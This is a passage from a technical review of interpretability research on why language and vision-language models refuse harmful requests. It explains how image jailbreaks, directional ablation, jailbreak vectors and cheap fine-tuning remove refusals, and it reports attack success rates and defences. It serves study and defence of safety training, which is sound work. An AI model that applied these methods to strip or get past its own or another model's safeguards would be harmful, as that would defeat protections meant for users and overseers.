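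A separation between image and text activations doesn't explain why refusals fail. A model has to represent images differently from text to answer questions about them, so even a perfectly safe model would probably show it.

Their intervention is more informative. They estimated how far a meaningless image moves the activation and then reversed the movement:

*h*\* = *h*(image) + α[*h*(text) − *h*(meaningless image)]

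Here α sets the strength of the correction. The best version reduced LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, while the model's score on a science test fell only from 68.0 to 66.1. The recovery with blank images is less surprising, because if the user's image is the same meaningless image and α is 1, the formula gives exactly *h*(text), the text-only activation.

### Harmful inputs that read as safe

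Zou and colleagues tested whether images shift activations in a particular direction. For each image input, they made a text version with the same prompt and a caption in place of the picture. A typical prompt might ask how to make "this product" alongside a picture of a bomb.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, linear probes distinguished safe from unsafe text inputs with about 90% accuracy. Probes trained and tested on image inputs reached only about 65%. When Zou and colleagues applied the text probes to image inputs, the probes classified as safe about 95% of the safe inputs and about 70% of the unsafe inputs.

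They then defined a safety direction *s* as the average activation for safe text minus the average for unsafe text. The shift caused by an image is

*m* = *x*(image version) − *x*(caption version)

The cosine similarity between *m* and *s* is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the average shift, it was above 0.7 in successful attacks and below 0.2 in failed ones. Blank images also moved activations towards the safe side. Zou and colleagues concluded that images make the model classify harmful requests as safe, which would be a recognition failure.

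The cosine result is weaker support for this than it appears, because Zou and colleagues measured only at the last input token. Zhao and colleagues later found that, in text models, activations at that token mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. So *s* may represent "about to comply" as much as "safe", in which case successful attacks would align with it almost by definition.

The 65% accuracy is better evidence of misperception. A probe trained on image inputs could have used any direction that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, yet it did little better than guessing.

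### Removing the shift towards "safe"

Zou and colleagues turned their finding into a correction called ShiftDC. It calculates the part of the image's shift that lies along the safety direction and subtracts it:

*x̂* = *x*(image version) − [(*m* · *s*) / ‖*s*‖²] *s*

Suppose *s* is (1, 2), the caption version has activation (1, 1) and the image version has (6, 6). The shift *m* is (5, 5), so *m* · *s* = 15 and ‖*s*‖² = 5. The correction subtracts 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6) from the image version's activation, which leaves (3, 0). This lowers its dot product with *s* from 18 to 3, the same as the caption version's.

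The two products always match after the correction. ShiftDC therefore gives an image input the safety reading of its caption and preserves everything at right angles to *s*, including most of the information about the picture. This makes its success hard to interpret. The model may refuse because the caption puts the harm into words, not because it had recognised the harm in the picture. But the model writes the caption itself, so a caption that names the harm shows that the model could identify it when asked to describe the picture.

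The table shows attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench, again counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

| Model | Text | Generated picture | Printed words | Printed words with ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2% | 37.8% | 60.5% | 32.1% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0% | 72.0% | 43.3% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6% | 43.3% | 69.0% | 41.7% |
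| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2% | 49.3% | 74.4% | 45.4% |

With ShiftDC, the rate for printed words fell below the rate for plain text in every model. On FigStep, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate fell from 62.4% to 8.5%. The correction had almost no effect on general visual ability. LLaVA's score on the MM-Vet test went from 30.5 to 30.4.

On average, attacks with generated pictures succeeded less often than plain text in three of the five models and only slightly more often in the other two. This is a problem for the theory, because if any image moves a request towards "safe", generated pictures should also have made the attacks more successful. The results varied by type of request. For illegal activity, the attack success rate for LLaVA was 10.2% with text, 25.1% with a generated picture and 70.3% with printed words. For malware, a generated picture lowered the rate from 59.6% to 18.8%.

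Even this ranking of image types is uncertain. Guo and colleagues found that generated pictures worked better than printed words in five of their six models. They also reported a success rate of 86.6% for generated pictures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, nearly twice the 45.4% that Zou and colleagues found. Differences in scoring could explain some of this. When Guo and colleagues compared a keyword list with the Llama Guard classifier, their results matched about as often as expected by chance.

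### Recognised but not refused

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (March 2026), Wei, Li and colleagues challenged the claim of misperception. They objected that Zou and colleagues had used requests whose harm appeared only in the picture. Fraud and privacy violations are hard to depict, so a model might miss them because the picture is unclear. They also objected that rewording the prompt to remove the harm might itself weaken refusal. This second objection matters less for the activation comparisons, because Zou and colleagues used the same reworded prompt in the image and caption versions.

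Wei and colleagues kept the harmful request in the text and added an image. They sorted inputs into harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations, the direction of greatest variation separated harmful from harmless inputs, and the second separated refused from answered requests. Linear probes distinguished all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. A substantial share of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk, law or ethics. Wei and colleagues concluded that the model detects the harm but fails to act on it by refusing.

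Both papers studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, but one found harmful and harmless image inputs mixed while the other found them clearly separate, most likely because they used different inputs. If the prompt asks how to break into a house, the activations can carry that information whatever the picture shows, but if it says only "this activity", the model has to work out the harm from the picture. Images could then cause action failures with the first kind of prompt and recognition failures with the second, much as low-resource languages seem to cause both.

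Some of the evidence from Wei and colleagues is also inconclusive. They too measured at the last input token, so a probe that separates refused from answered requests may mainly detect whether the model is about to refuse. Probes that separate answered harmful requests from harmless ones are more relevant, but they could be relying on topic or style. The warnings in the model's answers are stronger evidence, because they show that it detected the harm at some point, though possibly only after it had begun to answer.

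Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak direction *d*, of length one, that runs from the average activation of refused requests to that of answered ones. The part of an image's effect that lies along it is

*j* = [*h*(image and text) − *h*(text)] · *d*

This jailbreak-related shift was larger for requests the model answered than for those it refused, and close to zero for harmless inputs. It also grew with the amount of harmful detail in the picture. When Wei and colleagues covered generated pictures with different amounts of noise, both the shift and the attack success rate increased as the picture became clearer.

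The defence subtracts *j* · *d* from the activation whenever the cosine between the shift and *d* is above 0.2. On LLaVA, with explicit requests from Li and colleagues' set, it reduced the attack success rate for generated pictures from 77.3% to 12.2%. Pushing activations the other way made the model answer between 67.7% and 80.1% of the harmful requests it had refused. These experiments show that *d* affects refusal, but not that the model had recognised the harm.

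Tests that moved the harm into the picture offer some support for a mixed explanation. With the defence in place, attacks on LLaVA succeeded 35.3% of the time when the harm was only in the picture, compared with 12.4% when it was also in the text. Both tests used the same requests, with pictures that also contained printed words. In some of the remaining failures, LLaVA may not have recognised the harm in the picture. For InternVL, a larger model, the defence reduced the success rate to 3.6% even when the harm was only in the picture.

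Wei and colleagues also tested the earlier corrections on LLaVA with explicit requests. ShiftDC reduced the rate only from 77.3% to 67.2%, and the correction by Liu and colleagues reduced it to 73.8% while halving the MM-Vet score. ShiftDC did better on ShareGPT4V, where it reduced the rate from 58.1% to 26.4%. These results suggest that neither correction works equally well across models and kinds of request, although they come from a competing group and the corrections may be sensitive to settings.

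### Whether one mechanism covers every attack

Blank images seem to weaken refusal mostly in older open models. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five newer models. A harmless, unrelated image had little effect on most of them. GPT-4o's attack success rate was 1.3% with the request alone, 0.0% with a harmless image and 28.4% with a collage built as an attack.

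The models also differed greatly in which attacks they resisted.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request printed in an image | 0% | 1% | 29% |
| Printed request in mirrored form | 81% | 2% | 96% |
| Collage of many pictures | 28% | 32% | 60% |
| Generated scene with invented context | 26% | 3% | 57% |

GPT-4o resisted plain printed text completely but answered most requests when the text was mirrored, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was vulnerable mainly to the collage. If every attack worked through the same shift, and the models differed only in how susceptible they were to it, they should have ranked similarly across attacks. The attacks may therefore work through different shifts, but a company's filters could also block some attacks before they reach the model, and models may differ in how well they read unusual text.

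Chen and colleagues then tried to find which property of the images was responsible. They kept the harmful instruction identical and replaced pictures related to the request with similar pictures made for other requests. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that jailbreak-related shifts were larger when the picture matched the text more closely. The other four models Chen and colleagues tested showed no significant effect. In Gemma, the success rate differed by 19 points when the padding and borders changed, a larger difference than relatedness made in Qwen. Chen and colleagues don't propose a mechanism.

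Attacks that make the model decode a hidden request add to the doubts. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compares a cipher made of pictures with an equivalent cipher made of words. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a harmful answer in at least one of five attempts for 40.9% of requests with the visual cipher and 10.7% with the textual one. With a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%. In each of the other five models, the five-attempt rates for the two ciphers differed by less than 10 percentage points, and in two of those models the textual cipher succeeded slightly more often.

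Riddles that hint at a forbidden concept succeeded more often as text than as pictures in every model with results for both. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, they succeeded 39.6% of the time as text and 13.8% as pictures. Azulay and colleagues attribute the difference to models misunderstanding the visual riddles more often. So refusal sometimes weakens mainly because the request is disguised, rather than because it includes an image.

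Azulay and colleagues also examined the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B while it processed pictures in which a harmless object had replaced a dangerous one. In the late layers, activation along the refusal direction was much lower than with the original pictures. When they converted activations from earlier layers into word predictions, words for the dangerous object still ranked highly. They suggest that the model may work out the hidden meaning only after the layers that would normally trigger a refusal, but they call this evidence preliminary. The word predictions also came from asking the model to name the object in one word, so they show that it inferred what the object was, not that it judged a request to be harmful.

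## Models that refuse alike but compute refusal differently

Since 2025, researchers have been able to look inside open models to check two inferences drawn from how models refuse. Chat models turn down requests about bombs, fraud and hate speech in much the same words, which suggests that a single mechanism produces all of these refusals. Similarly, when models trained by two different methods refuse equally often, this suggests that the methods taught them the same thing.

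### Several directions behind one refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals by removing one direction from each model's activations. The result was consistent with a single refusal mechanism, but they selected only the best candidate direction for each model, so their method couldn't show whether there were others.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. The resulting directions removed refusals about as well as difference-in-means directions, and lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less on average.

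Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for sets of directions at right angles to each other whose mixtures, with any positive weights, would also control refusal. Such mixtures form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In cones with more dimensions, though, more of the directions removed few refusals.

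Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute from the output of earlier ones. They therefore set a stricter test, in which ablating either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

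A search of this kind might find directions that can break refusal but that the model never uses itself. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to weaken one of the independent directions, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But the optimisation also rewarded an affirmative opening to the model's answer, as the usual suffix attack does, so weakening the direction may not fully explain the result. They also acknowledge that they trained every direction on the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

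### Why removing one direction can be enough

Suppose three directions, A, B and C, each carry a refusal signal, and a model refuses whenever the signals add up to more than 7. A typical harmful request produces signals of 6, 3 and 2.

| Removed | A | B | C | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 | Refuses |
| A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Complies |
| B | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | Refuses |
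| C | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | Refuses |
| B and C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Complies |

B and C contribute to the refusal, since removing both ends it, but a researcher who removes one direction at a time will conclude that only A matters. The effect of removing A also depends on the request. If another request produces signals of 1, 4 and 4, the total without A is 8, and the model still refuses.

Ablating a difference-in-means direction can remove even more, because the direction combines everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. If harmless requests average 0 on all three signals, the difference in means is (6, 3, 2), and ablating it from the typical request removes all 11 points.

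In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that the usual refusal direction combines several features. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreaks and fitted a linear map from its activations before this training to those after it. The change consisted of one dominant direction, which predicted refusal, and several smaller ones, one of which responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical". Some components were almost at right angles to the usual refusal direction but still predicted refusal well. However, Pan and colleagues picked the best of 100 components at each layer, which inflates this result.

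*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also covers refusals unrelated to safety. It computes 11 directions from different kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests with missing information and requests for things the model can't do. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together.

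Ablation distinguished the directions more clearly. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. These requests behave like the one with signals of 1, 4 and 4. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals of every kind, as expected.

The choice of steering direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy, asked for missing information or deflected. Readers could have noticed this variety in ordinary transcripts, so refusals seemed uniform partly because the tests used only harmful requests.

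Differences between refusal directions may also reflect how developers scheduled the training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) points out that chat models learn to decline questions they can't answer and requests they shouldn't answer from different data, often at different stages. In its experiments, which used one protocol for both kinds of refusal, models that learned safety refusals first lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The reverse order preserved both general ability and factual accuracy.

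Some of the redundancy appears only when researchers intervene inside a model. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2026), Prakash, Yeo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. They searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features whose removal turns refusals into harmful answers. Of the features they found, 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama were inactive on the prompts used.

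When Prakash and colleagues left these inactive features out of the ablation, successful jailbreaks among 861 prompts fell from about 284 to 103 in Gemma and from about 603 to 372 in Llama. Removing an inactive feature should have no effect, so these features must have become active once others were removed. In the example above, such a feature would be a fourth signal, D, that is normally 0 but rises to 4 when A is removed. Removing D alone changes nothing, but removing only A leaves 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, so the model still refuses.

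It is less certain that these features are backups. They may become active only because ablation has put the model into an unnatural state, and most of their descriptions concerned punctuation or programming.

Most kinds of refusal seem to respond to a common control, as the uniform refusals suggested. But the refusals did not show how many components feed into that control, or what happens when one of them fails.

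### Three ways to train the same base model

The same intervention can affect a model more or less strongly depending on how the model was trained. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that adding the refusal direction of the Llama-3.1-8B base model to a supervised fine-tuned version made that version refuse 85% of inputs. Adding it to the Instruct version, which had also gone through preference training, had less effect. But the two versions may differ in training data as well as training method.

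Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tried to isolate the method. They took the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each of them in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT, in which each example first explains why the request is safe or harmful.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the odds of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

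The training data wasn't perfectly matched across methods. SFT used 20,000 prompts, while ORPO, which also requires rejected answers, used 11,179. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the reasoning version.

Nguyen and colleagues ran three tests. WildJailbreak consists of disguised harmful requests, and their StrongREJECT set combines plain harmful requests with six kinds of attack. The table shows the attack success rate for both, and how many of the harmless requests in XSTest the model refused.

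| Model | Method | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama | Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma | Reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen | Reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
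| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

In Llama and Qwen, SFT with reasoning and SFT without it have overlapping 95% confidence intervals on WildJailbreak, so that test alone does not distinguish them. In Llama, however, the success rate on StrongREJECT is five times as high without reasoning. In Qwen, StrongREJECT doesn't distinguish the two methods clearly, but XSTest does, where one model refuses 62.4% of harmless requests and the other 24.0%. ORPO's WildJailbreak results differ from those of both SFT methods in all three models. Running all three tests would therefore have shown that the methods had changed the models differently. The reasoning was often visible too, because the Gemma and Qwen models trained on it wrote out their assessment before answering.

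### What differed inside

In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by reasoning SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the SFT and ORPO directions were strongest in the middle layers, while the reasoning SFT direction grew gradually stronger through the network.

Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching on one component at a time to find which parts of the network affect refusal. They replaced each component's output with its output from a harmless prompt. A score of 1 means the swap moved the model all the way from refusing to complying, and a negative score means the component's original output had been reducing refusal.

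In Llama after SFT, the largest effect on refusal came from a single attention head that worked against it, with a score of −0.33. After reasoning SFT, the largest effect came from the MLP block of layer 31 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately), with a score of +0.90. ORPO spread the effect over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both produced many components with similar effects, between +0.24 and +0.47, and only reasoning SFT produced a few dominant ones. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under every method.

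The base model influenced the result as much as the training method did. The distinct pattern for reasoning SFT is the most convincing finding because it appeared in all three models. But timing may explain part of that pattern, since a model trained to write an assessment first doesn't need to compute a refusal as soon as the prompt ends.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the random seed fixed, so it is also unclear how much two runs of the same method would differ. Even a single trained Gemma model responded differently to 18 of 256 harmless prompts across repeated tests.

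Steering gives the clearest example of models that behave alike but work differently. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction either at the layers where it was strongest or at those where patching had the largest effect. In Qwen after reasoning SFT, the two sets were the same late layers. The table shows attack success on 250 WildJailbreak requests, with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in brackets.

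| Qwen3-8B | No steering | Strength 10 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, layers with the strongest direction | 32.8% (59.0%) | 15.6% (59.5%) | 5.6% (30.0%) |
| SFT, layers with the largest patching effect | 31.2% (58.5%) | 29.6% (57.5%) | 20.4% (59.0%) |
| Reasoning SFT | 32.4% (64.5%) | 28.4% (64.0%) | 30.8% (59.0%) |

Both models' rates started at about 32%. At strength 10, steering halved the SFT model's rate without lowering its knowledge score, but had little effect on the reasoning model. No one could have detected this difference from a WildJailbreak score. At strength 20, the SFT model's rate of 5.6% is weaker evidence of safety, because its knowledge score had fallen close to the 25% expected from guessing. Each figure comes from a single run.

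Steering at strength 10 brought Llama's knowledge score to 4% or less under every method but hardly changed Gemma's. After ORPO, Gemma refused too much. Steering it away from refusal reduced its XSTest refusals from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

Nguyen and colleagues found the models' weaknesses with a behavioural test, by splitting the StrongREJECT results by type of attack. They nevertheless conclude that internal structure predicts weaknesses that standard behavioural tests can't detect. After SFT, Llama gave harmful answers to 65% of requests framed as role play. Qwen resisted such framing better but was weaker against encoded requests, and even its ORPO version answered 18.3% of those written without vowels. These rates are rough because there were 60 requests per type.

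The study's explanation for Llama and Gemma is that SFT concentrates refusal in attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. That fits Llama, but Gemma was about as vulnerable as Llama to reframed requests after SFT, with success rates of 50% to 60%, even though the study's patching results show Gemma's refusal spread evenly over many components.

### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

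Conversely, attacks that look different might share a mechanism. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had used only model outputs to sort jailbreaks into two families, those that exploit conflicting goals and those that take a form safety training never covered.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for common ground inside the models. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activation when a request is wrapped in that jailbreak:

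*v* = mean[*x*(request with jailbreak) − *x*(request alone)]

In four models that are easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreak types were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Subtracting the vector for one type often restored refusals under another. For example, subtracting a vector from prompts that dictate an agreeable opening made Qwen1.5-14B refuse a smuggling request with a nonsense suffix, which it had previously answered. Random vectors of the same length were much less effective. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the transfer also works between Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's two families. However, Ball and colleagues left out two of the clearest examples of unfamiliar form, the Base64 and ROT13 encodings.

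Some of the similarity follows from the method. Each vector comes from comparing a request the model refuses with a version it usually answers, so every vector should contain whatever separates refusing from complying. Subtracting that part would restore refusals even if each jailbreak had produced compliance in a different way. Ball and colleagues included a vector for translation into Italian, a jailbreak that didn't work, and it was much less similar to the others. The similarity is therefore not shared by all the vectors, but a common outcome would explain it as well as a common mechanism would.

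They also tested whether jailbreaks work by lowering the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. In most models, effective jailbreaks did lower this signal, but larger drops didn't clearly go with higher success rates. Removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors also made them only slightly less similar. Zhao and colleagues found that optimised suffixes leave the signal almost intact, which also counts against a single mechanism of this kind.

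Evidence for features specific to one attack is weaker. Pan and colleagues identified a small direction in layer 14 of their Llama model that they link to recognising PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. In a handmade example, the direction responded most to "happy", "help" and "imagine", which also appear in many other jailbreaks. They had also trained the model on known attacks, so the direction may show how a model learns to spot PAIR, rather than how PAIR gets past a model that hasn't learned to spot it.

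## Safety training undone by brief fine-tuning

In October 2023, three groups reported that a short round of further training could remove most of a chat model's refusals. As few as ten examples were enough, and some of the training sets contained nothing harmful. This suggested that safety training had only hidden the harmful capability, not removed it. Studies of weights and activations have since supported the conclusion that the capability remains, but early accounts of how safety training hides it have held up less well.

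### Ten examples for twenty cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights weren't public, but customers could upload training examples and query the modified model. The researchers then tested each fine-tuned model on the 330 HEx-PHI requests, which cover 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 judged the responses, using the same strict scoring as in the later prefilling tests.

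The experiments used three kinds of training data. The first was harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The second was ten harmless conversations in which the model calls itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carries out tasks such as writing something funny about cats. The third was ordinary instruction data from two public collections, Alpaca and Dolly. The table shows the rate of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning.

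| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama on them took five weight updates. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the obedience examples. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly did less damage, but that damage is usually unintended, since most people who use such data just want a better assistant.

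In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked eight open chat models from five organisations. They had GPT-4 write questions that it would refuse to answer, had an older OpenAI model answer them, and trained each chat model on 100 of the resulting pairs. The 200 test questions concerned illegal activity, hate speech and malware, which the training examples left out. The models gave prohibited answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the test questions before the attack, and to between 98.0% and 99.5% afterwards.

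The training examples were in English, but the effect also carried over to other languages. Llama-2-13B-Chat's rate rose from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. Its average score on six general tests fell only slightly, from 55.8 to 55.1.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that a larger model was no harder to attack. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and trains two much smaller matrices, whose product is added to it. With one GPU and less than $200, they reduced the model's refusals from 744 of 783 harmful requests to 5. Its MMLU score went from 0.62 to 0.63.

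### What the attacks could show

These results are strong evidence that the models had kept the capability. Ten conversations about obedience can't teach a model how fraud works, and 100 English examples that leave out malware can't teach it to explain malware in French, so the models must have relied on what they had learned before. This was to be expected, because safety training teaches a model to refuse and isn't directly aimed at deleting the knowledge it would need to comply.

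The ease of changing a behaviour with a few examples doesn't settle how deep in the network it lies. Qi and colleagues went further when they inferred that current safety training methods make "relatively surface-level changes to the model". But their own results show that a few examples can preserve refusals as well as remove them. When they mixed 100 examples of refusals with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate rose only to 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the refusals.

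The attacks also did not show whether fine-tuning removes what safety training added or leaves it in place and bypasses it, so researchers had to examine the weights to find out. The 2024 work on shallow alignment later traced much of the change to the first few tokens of the answer, but not to any part of the network.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In November 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues precisely defined the idea of a covering in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They worked with small models whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment, they trained a model mostly to count the letter "a" in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more "b" than "a".

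The model could then learn to count "b" properly, or it could go on counting "a" and add 1. Both methods give 3 for a string with two "a"s and three "b"s, but if the string has two "a"s and five "b"s, adding 1 to the count of "a" still gives 3, which is wrong. Jain and colleagues call a small addition like this "+ 1" a wrapper around the old ability.

When pretraining included very little counting of "b", the fine-tuned models did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. After a gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a" and made it perform poorly on the new task. A linear probe could also still recover the number of "a"s from the activations.

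Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a wrapper, though. When the weight updates were larger and the old ability had been useful only because of the quirk in the data, the probes recovered less of it. A model that counts letters also has no refusal behaviour for fine-tuning to remove. Jain and colleagues had good evidence about what fine-tuning does in small models, but it was still a hypothesis that it does the same to the safety training of chat models.

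### Weights that matter for refusal

If safety training adds a wrapper to a chat model, there should be a small set of weights whose removal ends refusals and does little other harm. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. They gave each weight *W* an importance score,

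*I* = |*W* · ∂*L*/∂*W*|

where *L* is the loss on an example answer. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were 0. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02, for instance, scores 0.01. They averaged the scores over many examples.

Removing the weights with the highest scores on refusals cut the 7B model's average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, presumably because a model needs many of the same weights to write any sensible answer. Wei and colleagues therefore also scored the weights on ordinary instructions, and removed only those that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Removing less than 3% of all weights this way raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

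Splitting each weight matrix into simple components, called ranks, and removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 gave a similar result. In one case, the model no longer refused 71% of plain harmful requests and still had an accuracy of 0.58.

This shows that refusals depend on a small part of the network, but it doesn't necessarily mean they are located there, since disabling one part can stop a behaviour that other parts produce. The scoring was also lenient, because any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack.

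Wei and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning attacks work by damaging these weights. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the 7B model on harmless Alpaca examples. If the attack depended on changing those weights, freezing them should have made it fail.

| Share of weights frozen | Attack success, 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
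| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples but made almost no difference against 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the existing safety mechanism. This would be easy, because a frozen weight still depends on the activations it receives, and a slight change in an earlier layer could stop it from having any effect.

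Harmful capability can come back after fine-tuning even when most of the weights that supported refusal are unchanged, so it is probably wrong, or at least incomplete, to describe fine-tuning as scraping off a thin layer.

### Toxic neurons that stayed in place

A month earlier, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, had described preference training as another kind of bypass. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train GPT-2 Medium, a small model that continues text, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Unlike refusal training, this teaches the model to avoid abusive language rather than to turn down requests.

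They concentrated on the MLP blocks, where the output for a token is a sum over neurons:

output = Σ *m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is a fixed vector stored in the weights, and *m*ᵢ is the neuron's activation, which depends on how well the token's current activation vector matches the neuron's key, another stored vector. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect toxic text and looked for neurons whose *v*ᵢ pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely.

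DPO reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic vectors, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons were less active, which Lee and colleagues traced to many tiny changes in earlier layers. Together, these changes moved the activations away from the keys that trigger those neurons.

To check this account, they multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons in the trained model by 10. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

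The changes made by DPO were spread across the network, whereas the wrapper that Jain and colleagues had described was concentrated in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suspected that the difference came from a term in DPO that penalises the model for moving far from its original predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so it can make larger changes in one place.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

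In November 2024, Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that this account was incomplete. They repeated the DPO experiment on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, and used activation patching to isolate the effect of the toxic neurons. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to the average values those neurons had after DPO, and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering those neurons' activations, the patched model should have produced about as little toxic text as the DPO-trained one.

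| Model | Original toxicity | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO | Share explained by toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
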